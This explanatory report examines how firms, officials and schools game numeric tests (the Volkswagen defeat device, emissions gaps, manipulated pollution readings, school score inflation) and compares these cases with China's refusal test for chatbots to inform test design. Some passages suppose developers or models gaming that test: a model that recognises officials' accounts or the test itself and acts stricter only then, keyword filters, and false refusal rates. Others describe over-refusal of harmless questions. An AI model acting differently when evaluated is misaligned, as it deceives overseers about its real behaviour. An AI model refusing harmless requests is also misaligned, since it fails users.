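The best-known abuse of such a test came to light through a small research contract. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars there emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, on certain routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know what diesel cars sold in the United States emitted on the road. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

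The university's team rented two diesel cars and obtained a third from a private owner. They fitted each car with portable equipment that measured its exhaust while they drove it on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

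| | First car | Second car | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km | Not tested |
| On the road, compared with the limit | 15 to 35 times | 5 to 20 times | At or below it, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

Thompson and colleagues did not name the makes, but the university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two high-emission cars were Volkswagens.

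Ordinary driving conditions could hardly explain the difference. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. The first car emitted more whenever its particle filter was burning off soot, but only by 19 to 97 percent, far too little to explain an excess of 15 times or more. The second car met the limit at a steady 120 km/h on flat motorway, so its equipment could control the gases.

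Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014. California's regulator retested them and found little improvement. The authorities refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen gave an adequate explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

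The software recognised the test by comparing the car's behaviour with the official procedure. The notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed its inputs as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On a dynamometer the wheels turn but nobody needs to steer, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched a test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

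US law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it. The first allegations covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, so the cars had passed the official test for seven model years. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it to buy back or repair nearly half a million cars. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

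### Lawful ways to get a better figure

Carmakers can also improve a test result without breaking the law. Reynaert and Sallee describe the many choices that the European test of the time left to carmakers. The rules did not expressly forbid companies to modify the cars they submitted. Companies removed optional equipment to save weight, and before measuring how easily the car rolled, they taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. The carmakers also paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests.

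None of this required software that recognised a test, and the customer's car worked the same way every day. But customers drove with mirrors and normal tyre pressures, so their cars used more fuel than the official figure. Engine tuning is closer to the legal boundary. A company might calibrate an engine to be especially efficient at the exact speeds and accelerations in the test schedule, which would have some of the same effect as Volkswagen's second calibration without needing a hidden switch.

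Developers could game refusal tests in similar ways. Filling the should-answer bank with easy questions is like taping over a car's seams before a test, because it follows the rules but produces a misleadingly good score. A developer whose service recognised the officials' accounts and became stricter only for them would be doing what Volkswagen did.

European regulators also checked less than American ones. ICCT (2015) reports that US authorities repeated the tests for about 15 percent of vehicles and published the results, while the European system did no repeat testing and kept results private. US regulators still missed Volkswagen's software for years, because the software could recognise a repeated test as easily as the original.

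### The gap between the laboratory and the road

For more than a decade the ICCT has compared official figures with records of real fuel use. Its 2018 update covers about 1.3 million cars from eight countries, according to a summary from the car parts association CLEPA (CLEPA's *ICCT*). Official carbon dioxide emissions of new cars fell 30 percent, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Over the same period the gap between official and real figures grew from about 8 percent to 39 percent. If those gaps are applied to the official figures, real emissions fell only about 10 percent, from roughly 184 grams per kilometre to 165.

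Drivers had bought their cars partly on the basis of the official figures. When the ICCT put the gap at 42 percent, it was costing them about €400 a year in extra fuel, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*.

The study by Reynaert and Sallee helps to show why the gap grew. They used records from a Dutch fuel-card company, which gave the litres bought and the odometer reading at each visit to a filling station. After removing unreliable entries they had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers. For each one they calculated:

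gap = (fuel used on the road − official fuel consumption) / official fuel consumption

The gap was about 12 percent for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. It began to rise sharply around 2007, when the EU announced its first binding limits on carbon dioxide from cars. No carmaker met the limits then, and a company that left its cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. The gap rose for each of the ten largest brands in the data.

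Most drivers had company cars and their employers paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could raise the gap in every year, but it would not explain a sharp rise unless their driving had also changed. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the car model, distance driven, season and age of the car. They had no unregulated group of European cars to compare against, so the case that regulation caused the gaming depends mainly on the timing.

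The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) compares petrol, diesel and hybrid cars built in 2009 and 2022, after converting the new test's results to the old test's scale. Official CO2 emissions fell by 19.5 percent, while real-world emissions fell by 5.8 percent, from 172 to 162 grams per kilometre. On the new test's scale, the gap between official and real-world emissions in 2022 was only about 14 percent.

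The carmakers' association ACEA objected that the ICCT's data were "not fully representative" and that the only official source was the fuel meters now built into new cars (Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). But the first data from those meters, for cars registered in 2022, showed a larger gap than the ICCT had found. Real consumption was 23.7 percent above the test result for petrol cars and 18.1 percent above it for diesels (Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*).

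A gap between official and real emissions can also come from a wrong assumption. Plug-in hybrids can run on battery or fuel, so their official emissions figure depends on a formula that estimates how much of the time people drive on the battery. Drivers charge these cars less than the formula assumed, and the cars emit about five times their official figure on average, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). According to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026), the EU corrected the formula in 2025 and planned a further correction for 2027, but a draft in the European Parliament would suspend the 2027 correction. A refusal score has the same weakness when the test's mix of questions differs from what users ask.

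### Who gains when firms game a test?

Reynaert and Sallee show that buyers can gain when a company inflates its figures, because meeting a strict rule honestly is expensive and companies pass on some of the cost. They simulated the Dutch car market with an emissions rule that required a 5 percent improvement, and let carmakers achieve it entirely by gaming the test. The table gives the effect, in euros per household, on buyers who don't know that the figures are wrong.

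| Situation | Effect of choosing the wrong car | Effect through prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emissions rule | −17 | −7 | −24 |
| Rule, where honest firms would comply by raising prices of thirstier cars | −17 | +232 | +215 |
| Rule, where honest firms would add cheap fuel-saving technology | −17 | −358 | −375 |

In the second case, honest compliance would have raised the median price by €1,860, an increase that gaming spared buyers. In the third, the technology would have saved buyers more in fuel than it added to the price, so gaming left them worse off. Whether gaming helps or hurts buyers therefore depends on how the company would have complied if it could not cheat.

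These totals leave out the harm from pollution. In the second case, gaming raised average emissions per car by 6.3 percent compared with honest compliance, and people also bought more cars. Valuing carbon dioxide at $40 a tonne, the study estimates that the difference between apparent and actual savings across Europe was $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. Much of that cost falls on people outside Europe or not yet born.

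The simulation also shows how one company's gaming puts pressure on the others. With the rule in place, a carmaker that gamed alone increased its profit by 38 percent on average, while one that stayed honest when all its competitors gamed lost 16 percent.

Chatbot users could gain or lose in the same way when a developer passes the should-refuse test by choosing easy questions. They may be better off if the developer would otherwise have made its model refuse more of everything, but they are worse off if it would otherwise have trained the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In both cases, the public loses whatever protection the stricter test was meant to provide.

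### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

A cut-off creates a reason to falsify results that fall just on the wrong side of it. From 2001 to 2010, Chinese cities reported a daily air pollution index, and a day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the index stayed at or below 100. The share of such days, p, contributed up to 20 points to a city's environmental grade:

points = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

A city with 74 percent blue-sky days scored 16 out of 20, and one with 85 percent or more scored the full 20. These scores could affect officials' promotion, but the cities reported their own readings.

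Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *’Effortless Perfection’*, obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities. They reasoned that a city can close factories to reduce pollution, but can't control the weather well enough to land repeatedly just inside the limit. Without manipulation, readings slightly below the cut-off should therefore be about as common as readings slightly above it. Their test compares the two:

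θ = ln(frequency just above the cut-off) − ln(frequency just below it)

For example, if a city reported 60 days just above the threshold and 120 just below it, θ would be −0.69. A value near zero would be unremarkable, but a clearly negative one suggests that someone recorded bad days as falling below the threshold.

For coarse particles, the pollutant responsible for most of the days that missed the target, 61 cities (55 percent of the sample) had a statistically significant jump of this kind. Chance alone would have produced about 5 percent. The researchers found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day met the target. They also compared similar cities in similar weather and found that suspicious readings were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility, when the wind had not cleared the pollution but residents were unlikely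 to notice it.

These results are indirect evidence, as Ghanem and Zhang stress, and do not show how many readings were false. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated, in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, that 4 to 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were manipulated each year. Stronger evidence came when China installed monitors that sent their readings automatically. Reported pollution rose, while satellites detected no change in the air, according to Greenstone, He and colleagues. Online searches for face masks then tripled, so the false readings had probably led some people to go without protection.

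The previous section suggested looking for a similar jump in the refusal rates that developers report. The air-quality study shows why such a jump would be harder to interpret. Even honest reports could cluster just above 95 percent, because a developer can adjust its model until it refuses 286 of 300 questions and then stop.

### Unmonitored days in the United States

Accurate readings can still mislead if people behave differently when someone is measuring. Many American air monitors collect particles on a filter only one day in six, which costs about half as much as daily sampling. The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

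Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to study air pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and estimated particle pollution over areas of 10 by 10 kilometres. From 2001 to 2013, the air around these monitors contained 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

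Since pollution has no natural six-day cycle, the monitoring schedule is the most likely cause. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared once a monitor that ran every sixth day closed. The gap grew to more than 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been clean. A county that breaks the limit can face tighter controls on its factories and lose federal money for roads.

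Local governments may have helped make the air cleaner on days when the monitor was running. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely on those days to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. The pollution gap was also more common in areas with many wood-product factories, which often run below full capacity and can presumably choose when to cut back.

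An average of 1.6 percent is small compared with Volkswagen's excess, and most of the pollution these monitors recorded would have been the same on any day. But a small change can decide whether a county near the limit passes. Some officials may have gone further and switched monitors off when they expected bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

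### Did the limits still reduce pollution?

There is good evidence that cars became more fuel-efficient, though by less than the official figures suggest. In the Dutch records, real fuel consumption fell from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2008 to 5.9 for those released in 2014. Some of that improvement might have happened without a rule. But Reynaert, in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, attributed a 14 percent drop in official emissions after the EU introduced its limits to a mixture of gaming and new technology, so part of the response was real engineering.

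Thompson and colleagues found that even the two Volkswagens met some of their limits on the road. Carbon monoxide was well below the legal level in all three cars, and particle mass from the two Volkswagens was within the limit. Volkswagen cheated on nitrogen oxides but controlled these other pollutants in the same cars. A diesel could also meet the nitrogen oxide limit, as the third car did in most kinds of driving.

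Air-quality limits have had real effects too. Zou cites earlier studies in which local governments cleaned up the air around monitors that had recorded violations. The improvements were very local, which is consistent with officials targeting the monitor readings, but people living nearby still breathed cleaner air. Ghanem and Zhang report that particle pollution in China had fallen significantly since 2005, despite the doubtful readings. Greenstone and colleagues credit the later automatic monitors with helping the government's campaign against pollution.

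### How a refusal test compares

The Chinese refusal test has the same features that made the car and air-quality tests easy to game, but it lacks the feature that let outsiders discover the gaming.

| | Car emissions test | Chinese refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A published schedule of speeds | Question banks that the developer writes, followed by officials' own questions |
| Cut-off | A legal limit in grams per kilometre | At least 95 percent and at most 5 percent refused |
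| Timing | Before the model goes on sale | Before the service launches |
| What the tester measures | The mass of a gas | People's judgements of written replies |
| Repeating it in ordinary use | Portable equipment measures the same gas | Someone must first decide which real requests the model should refuse |

A developer has more control over its own test than a carmaker had, because it knows the questions and also chooses them. The officials' test is harder to prepare for, and the European car tests of the time had no close equivalent. A chatbot can also change more after approval than a car usually does.

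The greatest difference between emissions tests and refusal tests is that a refusal rate depends on the set of questions used. A gram of nitrogen oxides is the same in a laboratory and on a mountain road, so the West Virginia team could directly compare measurements from the two. If a model refuses 96 percent of should-refuse questions in the official test and 80 percent in a researcher's own test, the developer may have gamed the official test, the model may have detected it, or the researcher's questions may be harder.

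Chatbots are easier to check than cars in one respect, because a researcher can send a public chatbot thousands of questions from a desk, while a road test requires a car loaded with a few hundred kilograms of people and equipment. But the West Virginia team knew the legal limit, the test schedule and the same cars' laboratory results. A researcher who finds that a chatbot answers 20 percent of harmful requests has no published official result to compare with that figure.

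## What happened when schools were judged by test scores?

American schools have worked under numeric pass marks for decades. The best-known system, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, improved younger pupils' mathematics. But where states rewarded or punished schools for their scores on an official test, those scores could rise several times faster than scores on a test with no consequences.

### How No Child Left Behind worked

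The Act built on older state tests. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that by the end of the 1970s at least 29 states had minimum competency tests, which pupils typically had to pass to graduate from high school. Pass marks were low and pupils could retake the tests many times. In 1989 one researcher called the policy "legislated as a lion but implemented as a lamb". A 1983 government report, *A Nation at Risk*, objected instead that the minimum tended to become the maximum.

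No Child Left Behind moved most of the pressure from pupils to schools. States had to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. Each state chose its own test and the score that counted as "proficient". The share of proficient pupils had to reach a target that rose over time to 100 percent in 2014. A state that started at 40 percent in 2002 would have needed to gain an average of five percentage points a year.

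The targets applied to the school as a whole and to groups within it, such as poor pupils, ethnic minorities and pupils with disabilities. A school that received federal money for poor pupils and missed its targets two years running had to let pupils transfer elsewhere. If it kept missing them, it had to offer free tutoring, then accept measures such as a new curriculum, and finally restructure, which could mean replacing most of its staff. In 2006–07, more than 10,000 schools were listed as needing improvement and more than 2,500 faced the harsher measures, according to RAND's *Improving Accountability in Public Education*.

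No state was going to reach 100 percent, and in 2011 the federal government began granting waivers. A successor law in 2015 kept the tests but gave states more control over targets and penalties. Congress had not changed that law by October 2025, though WestEd's *Refining Statewide School Accountability Systems* (2025) describes doubts about how strongly the government would enforce it.

### Score inflation in Kentucky and Texas

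To find out whether higher scores reflect more learning, researchers compare scores on the official test with scores on a second test that covers similar material but has no consequences for schools. If pupils have become better at mathematics, scores should rise on both. The usual second test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which outsiders give to a sample of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one pupil could get through.

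In an early case, Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools in the 1990s according to changes in their scores on the state's own test, KIRIS. A 1998 RAND report by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared these changes with the state's results on NAEP, a national test. Gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP. Over two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but not at all on NAEP.

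In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky's teachers credited the first score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. By January 1998, the people who had written a report for the state were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without changes to the system, according to Education Week (1998).

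Texas had even more at stake. Pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate, and scores affected the evaluation of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared fourth graders in 1994 with fourth graders in 1998, and measured the change as an effect size:

effect size = (later average − earlier average) / standard deviation of the scores

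In reading, the gain was 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations on NAEP and 0.31 to 0.49 on TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. If scores follow a bell curve, the NAEP gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th or 56th, and the TAAS gain would move the same pupil to between the 62nd and the 69th. Reading scores also rose across the country, so little of the NAEP gain was specific to Texas.

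The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On TAAS, black and Hispanic pupils were quickly catching up with white pupils, but on NAEP the gaps were larger and had widened slightly. An official who relied on the state test could have concluded that a policy was working for the pupils who most needed help when, judged by NAEP, it was not.

A smaller study had first made Klein and colleagues suspicious. They had given their own tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. The table shows how closely the schools' average results agreed. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank and space the schools identically, and 0 means they are unrelated.

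| Measures compared across 20 schools | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Researchers' mathematics test and researchers' practical science test | 0.71 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.85 |
| TAAS mathematics and researchers' mathematics test | 0.02 |
| Share of poor pupils and researchers' mathematics test | −0.72 |
| Share of poor pupils and TAAS mathematics | 0.13 |

A school's result in the state mathematics test was therefore almost no help in predicting its result in another mathematics test. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from these twenty schools, a small and unrepresentative group from one part of the state. But even if the schools had been a random sample, the results would imply a true correlation between the two mathematics tests below about 0.5, much lower than is normal for such tests.

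Other explanations account for some of the evidence. The state test, TAAS, was too easy for some pupils to show further progress, which would make the gap between ethnic groups look smaller than it was. But this would also hold down the gains on TAAS, so it makes the difference in gains between the two tests harder to explain. The tests also did not cover exactly the same skills. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, accepts that most such studies cannot separate the effects of this mismatch from those of test preparation, but argues that a large enough gap between two similar tests makes inflation likely.

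The Texas paper was contentious, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes. It came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the state's governor was a candidate, and seemed to contradict an earlier RAND report praising Texas's NAEP results. Toenjes (2005) later critiqued it in *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?* Klein and colleagues said that the two RAND studies had asked different questions, and they did find a real improvement. Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 in mathematics on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than the national average, though the gain on the state test was much larger.

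### When teaching to the test is good teaching

Teachers can inflate scores without doing anything dishonest. Koretz describes a test as a weighted mixture of many elements. Each has a weight in the test, w, and a weight in what people want the score to tell them, v. If p is how well pupils have mastered each element, then:

test score = Σ w × p

real mastery = Σ v × p

Suppose a teacher notices that statistics never comes up in the state test and moves those lessons to fractions. The figures below are invented.

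| Topic | Importance (v) | Weight in test (w) | Mastery before | Mastery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 40% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Geometry | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Statistics | 30% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Test score | | | 50% | 62% |
| Real mastery | | | 50% | 52% |

The score rises by 12 points and real mastery by two. The test measures fractions and geometry correctly, but the error comes from treating those topics as representative of the whole subject. Koretz calls shifting lessons toward tested topics reallocation, which can be good for pupils if those topics are more important than the ones they replace.

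Coaching is different because it makes pupils seem better than they are even at the tested topic. Koretz's example is advice in a test-preparation book for Massachusetts pupils to memorise common sets of whole numbers that fit Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who has memorised these can find the long side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4, but may not be able to when the short sides are 2 and 3.

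In the example, if the test had weighted each topic by its importance, the score would have risen by only two points. The teacher could then have raised it further only by improving pupils' mastery of the whole subject, so teaching to the test would have been the same as teaching well. No real test can cover everything, but if teachers cannot predict which parts will come up, the best way to prepare pupils is still to teach the whole subject.

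State tests were often easy to predict. Texas released its questions after each round, and the next year's test used much the same question types, wording and graphics. Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak studied individual questions from three states' tests in the No Child Left Behind years. They found that, year after year, a few skills accounted for a large share of the marks and the tests left others out. Pupils did better on questions about skills that had come up often in earlier tests, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on those skills.

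Scores can become inflated even when the test matches the official curriculum. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that some of the worst score inflation on record was in Kentucky, whose test was based on the state's own standards. Even if every question on such a test is worthwhile, the test can still encourage teachers to drop worthwhile material that it leaves out.

### Pupils near the cut-off and pupils left out

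When a school has a target for its share of proficient pupils, it gains much more from helping some pupils than others. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and extra tutoring adds five points. Tutoring a pupil who scores 57 would raise the school's proficiency rate, but tutoring one who scores 30 or 85 would not change it.

In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) looked for this pattern in Chicago. They compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2002, when No Child Left Behind had just attached consequences to it, with fifth graders who had taken it a year earlier and had similar scores in third grade. They also studied a local reform from 1996 that created similar pressure. After both changes, pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did not improve in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

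The reforms still helped many children, and the gains among pupils in the middle were not necessarily inflated. But the study suggests that the position of the cut-off decides which pupils get the teachers' time. Raising it would shift attention towards stronger pupils and lowering it towards weaker ones, even if the total amount of teaching stayed the same.

A school can also raise its average by testing fewer weak pupils. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that after Florida introduced its test, schools became more likely to classify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled, which kept their scores out of the school's result. The change was greatest in schools with many poor pupils, which were most at risk of a bad rating. Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP while the country as a whole excluded fewer. Texas also held more pupils back a year, which raises a grade's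 average because the weakest pupils reach it later or drop out first.

No Child Left Behind tried to stop schools from excluding pupils by requiring them to test at least 95 percent of each group. But exclusions can also distort the second test, NAEP. According to the researcher Lauress Wise's figures, the share of Kentucky fourth graders excluded from NAEP's reading test rose from 3.9 percent in 1994 to 8.9 percent in 1998, while the average score rose 5.9 points to 217.5. If the extra five percent of pupils would have scored 40 points below the others (a hypothetical figure), including them would have lowered the 1998 average by two points, and the remaining gain would have been too small to rule out chance.

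Wise could estimate the real effect because Kentucky's own test covered all fourth graders, including those left out of NAEP. This let a test with consequences serve as a check on NAEP, which had none. The gain was as large as first reported, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999), although a critic disputed this.

### Teachers who changed the answers

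Some teachers cheated. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened. Jacob and Levitt warn that "bright line rules", under which everything depends on which side of a line a result falls, often lead to this kind of behaviour.

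Their method looked for two signs of cheating in the same classroom. The first was a jump in scores that disappeared the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The second was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same string of answers to hard questions after making different mistakes on easy ones. A teacher who fills in the same block of answers on many sheets after the test leaves both signs.

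Chicago's school system tested the cheating-detection method in 2002 by giving more than 100 classrooms a second, closely supervised test. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, in its account of the two papers, explains that the method could also clear good teachers, because other classrooms with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept those gains. The temptation to cheat could be strong, since some California teachers could earn as much as $25,000 in merit pay for large gains in their school's scores.

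### Where pupils really gained

The best evidence of real benefits comes from tests and outcomes that schools had no reason to manipulate. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) compares states that already had similar systems with states that did not, because the Act applied everywhere at once and left no state unaffected. The Act changed less in states that already had such systems, so if it worked, NAEP scores should have risen more in the others.

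Dee and Jacob found that results improved in mathematics but not in reading. Younger pupils gained most in mathematics, especially those from disadvantaged backgrounds, and the effect for fourth graders was a little over 0.2 standard deviations. For comparison, Klein and colleagues cite an effect of about 0.25 on third-grade reading from a well-known experiment with smaller classes in Tennessee. Schools also spent more money and moved teaching time towards the two tested subjects, so some of the gain in mathematics may have come from time taken away from untested subjects.

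In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated each high school partly by its pass rates, so a school could be at risk of the lowest rating, Low Performing, or close to earning a better one. The researchers compared pupils whose schools faced these different pressures.

Schools in danger of the lowest rating raised their pupils' scores on the official test. Those pupils were later more likely to have attended college and completed a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. It is hard to see how drilling for the test alone could have raised their pay eight years later.

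Schools trying for a higher rating produced no overall benefit, and their lowest-scoring pupils later had much less education and lower earnings. In Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, Deming and colleagues explain why results differed between these schools and those near the bottom. Schools near the top had only a few failing pupils and seem to have responded mainly by exempting them from the test. Schools near the bottom had too many failing pupils to exempt, so they had to teach them.

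This also helps to reconcile the two Texas studies. The state's scores were inflated on average, as Klein and colleagues argued, but some schools under the same system had improved their pupils' lives, and an average gap between two tests cannot show which ones.

### How school tests compare with refusal tests

Most of what schools did has a counterpart in China's refusal test. The table matches each response with something a developer could do.

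| Response in schools | Counterpart in a refusal test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Extra help for pupils near the cut-off | Training on questions that the model refuses only some of the time | The developer can find these questions in minutes by asking each one repeatedly |
| Exempting weak pupils | Declaring a model specialised, or dropping a language | Every user loses the topic or language |
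| Teaching predictable topics | Training on the question bank | The developer writes the bank |
| Changing pupils' answers | Reporting a false refusal rate | Officials question the model themselves |

Effort near the cut-off works slightly differently for a model, because each question in a refusal test takes the place of a pupil. A question that the model refuses seven times in ten is like a pupil just below the cut-off, since a little training may make the refusal reliable. A question that the model always answers may need much more work, yet it counts the same towards the refusal rate even if it is more dangerous.

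The Texas results suggest that a developer's response may also depend on how far its model starts below the pass mark. With a bank of 500 should-refuse questions, a model at 94 percent needs only five more refusals to pass, and its developer can deal with those questions one by one. A model at 80 percent needs 75 more, which gives its developer a better reason to improve how the model recognises harmful requests in general. The comparison with schools is imperfect, because a keyword filter can block 75 questions almost as easily as five, while a school has no such shortcut for teaching 75 pupils.

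Exempting topics can also be easier to defend than exempting pupils. A child with low scores still needs to learn to read, but an AI mathematics tutor has little need to discuss history.

Speed is a larger difference. A school gets one official result a year and cannot teach the same year again, whereas a developer can retrain a model and retest it within days. The developer can therefore fix a real fault much sooner, but can also try many versions and keep one that scores well by chance. If 20 versions all have a true refusal rate of 93 percent and each is tested on a new sample of 300 questions, the chance that at least one passes the should-refuse test is about 89 percent.

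Schools also face only one kind of error in a test like TAAS. Too much preparation takes time from other lessons, but it doesn't make pupils too good at fractions. Too much safety training can make a model too ready to refuse, which directly harms people with harmless questions. The 5 percent limit gives developers a reason to watch for this second kind of error, which schools never had to consider.

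Finally, researchers could judge Texas schools by their pupils' education and earnings years later, because state records linked these to each pupil's school. No similar records link a chatbot's reply to what the user did next. If a model refuses to explain the warning signs of a stroke, the company's logs may show the refusal, but not whether the person called an ambulance.

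## Which test designs are harder to game?

A numeric test is harder to game when the people who take it cannot predict the questions or choose the examiner. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where pollution audits became much more accurate after factories stopped choosing and paying their own auditors. The factories then polluted less. Other designs have weaker evidence or greater drawbacks, such as requiring someone to read users' conversations.

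### Publishing or hiding the questions

A regulator that publishes its test questions tells developers what to fix and what they can ignore. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares the choice of whether to publish test questions with the policing of speeding. If the police announce where they will patrol, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers face some risk everywhere, but less than they would at an announced patrol. This deters them only if the expected fine still outweighs the gain from speeding. Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test requires when pupils find learning hard.

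The same reasoning applies to a refusal test. Suppose a model might handle n subjects badly and the regulator can test only m of them. The developer spends c to fix how the model handles a subject, and loses K for each tested subject the model fails.

- If the regulator announces the m subjects, the developer fixes them when K > c and ignores the rest.
- If the regulator hides them, the developer fixes all n subjects when (m/n) × K > c, and otherwise fixes none.

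In the table, n is 1,000, m is 100 and K is 50. The middle column shows a compromise in which the regulator names 400 subjects and draws its 100 from them.

| Cost of fixing one subject | Subjects fixed if the regulator announces all 100 | If it names a pool of 400 | If it hides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the subjects works best when the cost of fixing them is low, but achieves nothing once that cost rises above 5. At a cost of 10 the compromise is best, because a one in four chance of a test on each named subject makes fixing it worthwhile. In policing, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) similarly shows that occasional periods of unusually heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. A regulator could likewise pick a new pool of subjects by lottery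 every few months.

Real developers differ from this model in two important ways. First, training on one subject often improves an AI model's handling of similar ones, which makes it easier to fix everything and strengthens the case for hiding which subjects will be tested. Second, if a regulator publishes the exact questions, a developer can easily block them with a keyword filter without fixing anything. Announcing subjects is therefore safer than announcing questions.

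Developers can object that they don't get fair notice when a test is hidden. A developer that fails may not know whether its model broke a rule or the examiner had unusual views. The objection is strongest for vague risks such as harming the national image, because the test questions may be the clearest guide to what the rule means. A developer that has to guess will probably make its model refuse anything close to the subject.

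Fair notice arguably requires public rules but not public test questions. Learner drivers know the rules of the road and what the examiner will mark, but not what they will meet on the day. A regulator can publish the subjects, the definition of a refusal and some old questions while keeping the current ones secret, much as AILuminate releases practice prompts and hides others. The regulator can also show developers the questions they failed and let them appeal, although it would then have to replace those questions. None of this helps if the rules are so vague that two examiners would mark the same reply differently.

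China's system combines a test that developers write themselves with a hidden test from officials. The standard's monthly updates do little to make the developers' own test less predictable, because developers write the new questions too. Developers get too little notice of what the hidden test will require, because the standard contains neither sample questions nor a definition of a refusal.

### Adding questions that nobody has prepared for

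Even hidden questions become familiar if each year's test resembles the last. Comparing scores with those from a separate test such as NAEP can reveal the resulting inflation. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that a suitable second test often doesn't exist. NAEP covers only three grades and does not run every year, and pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them.

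Koretz and Béguin propose adding audit questions to the official test. Some would cover important material that the test usually leaves out, and others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For example, pupils who have memorised the 3, 4, 5 triangle might get a calculator and a right-angled triangle whose longest side is not a whole number. If pupils do much worse on the audit questions than on the usual ones, preparation has probably inflated their scores.

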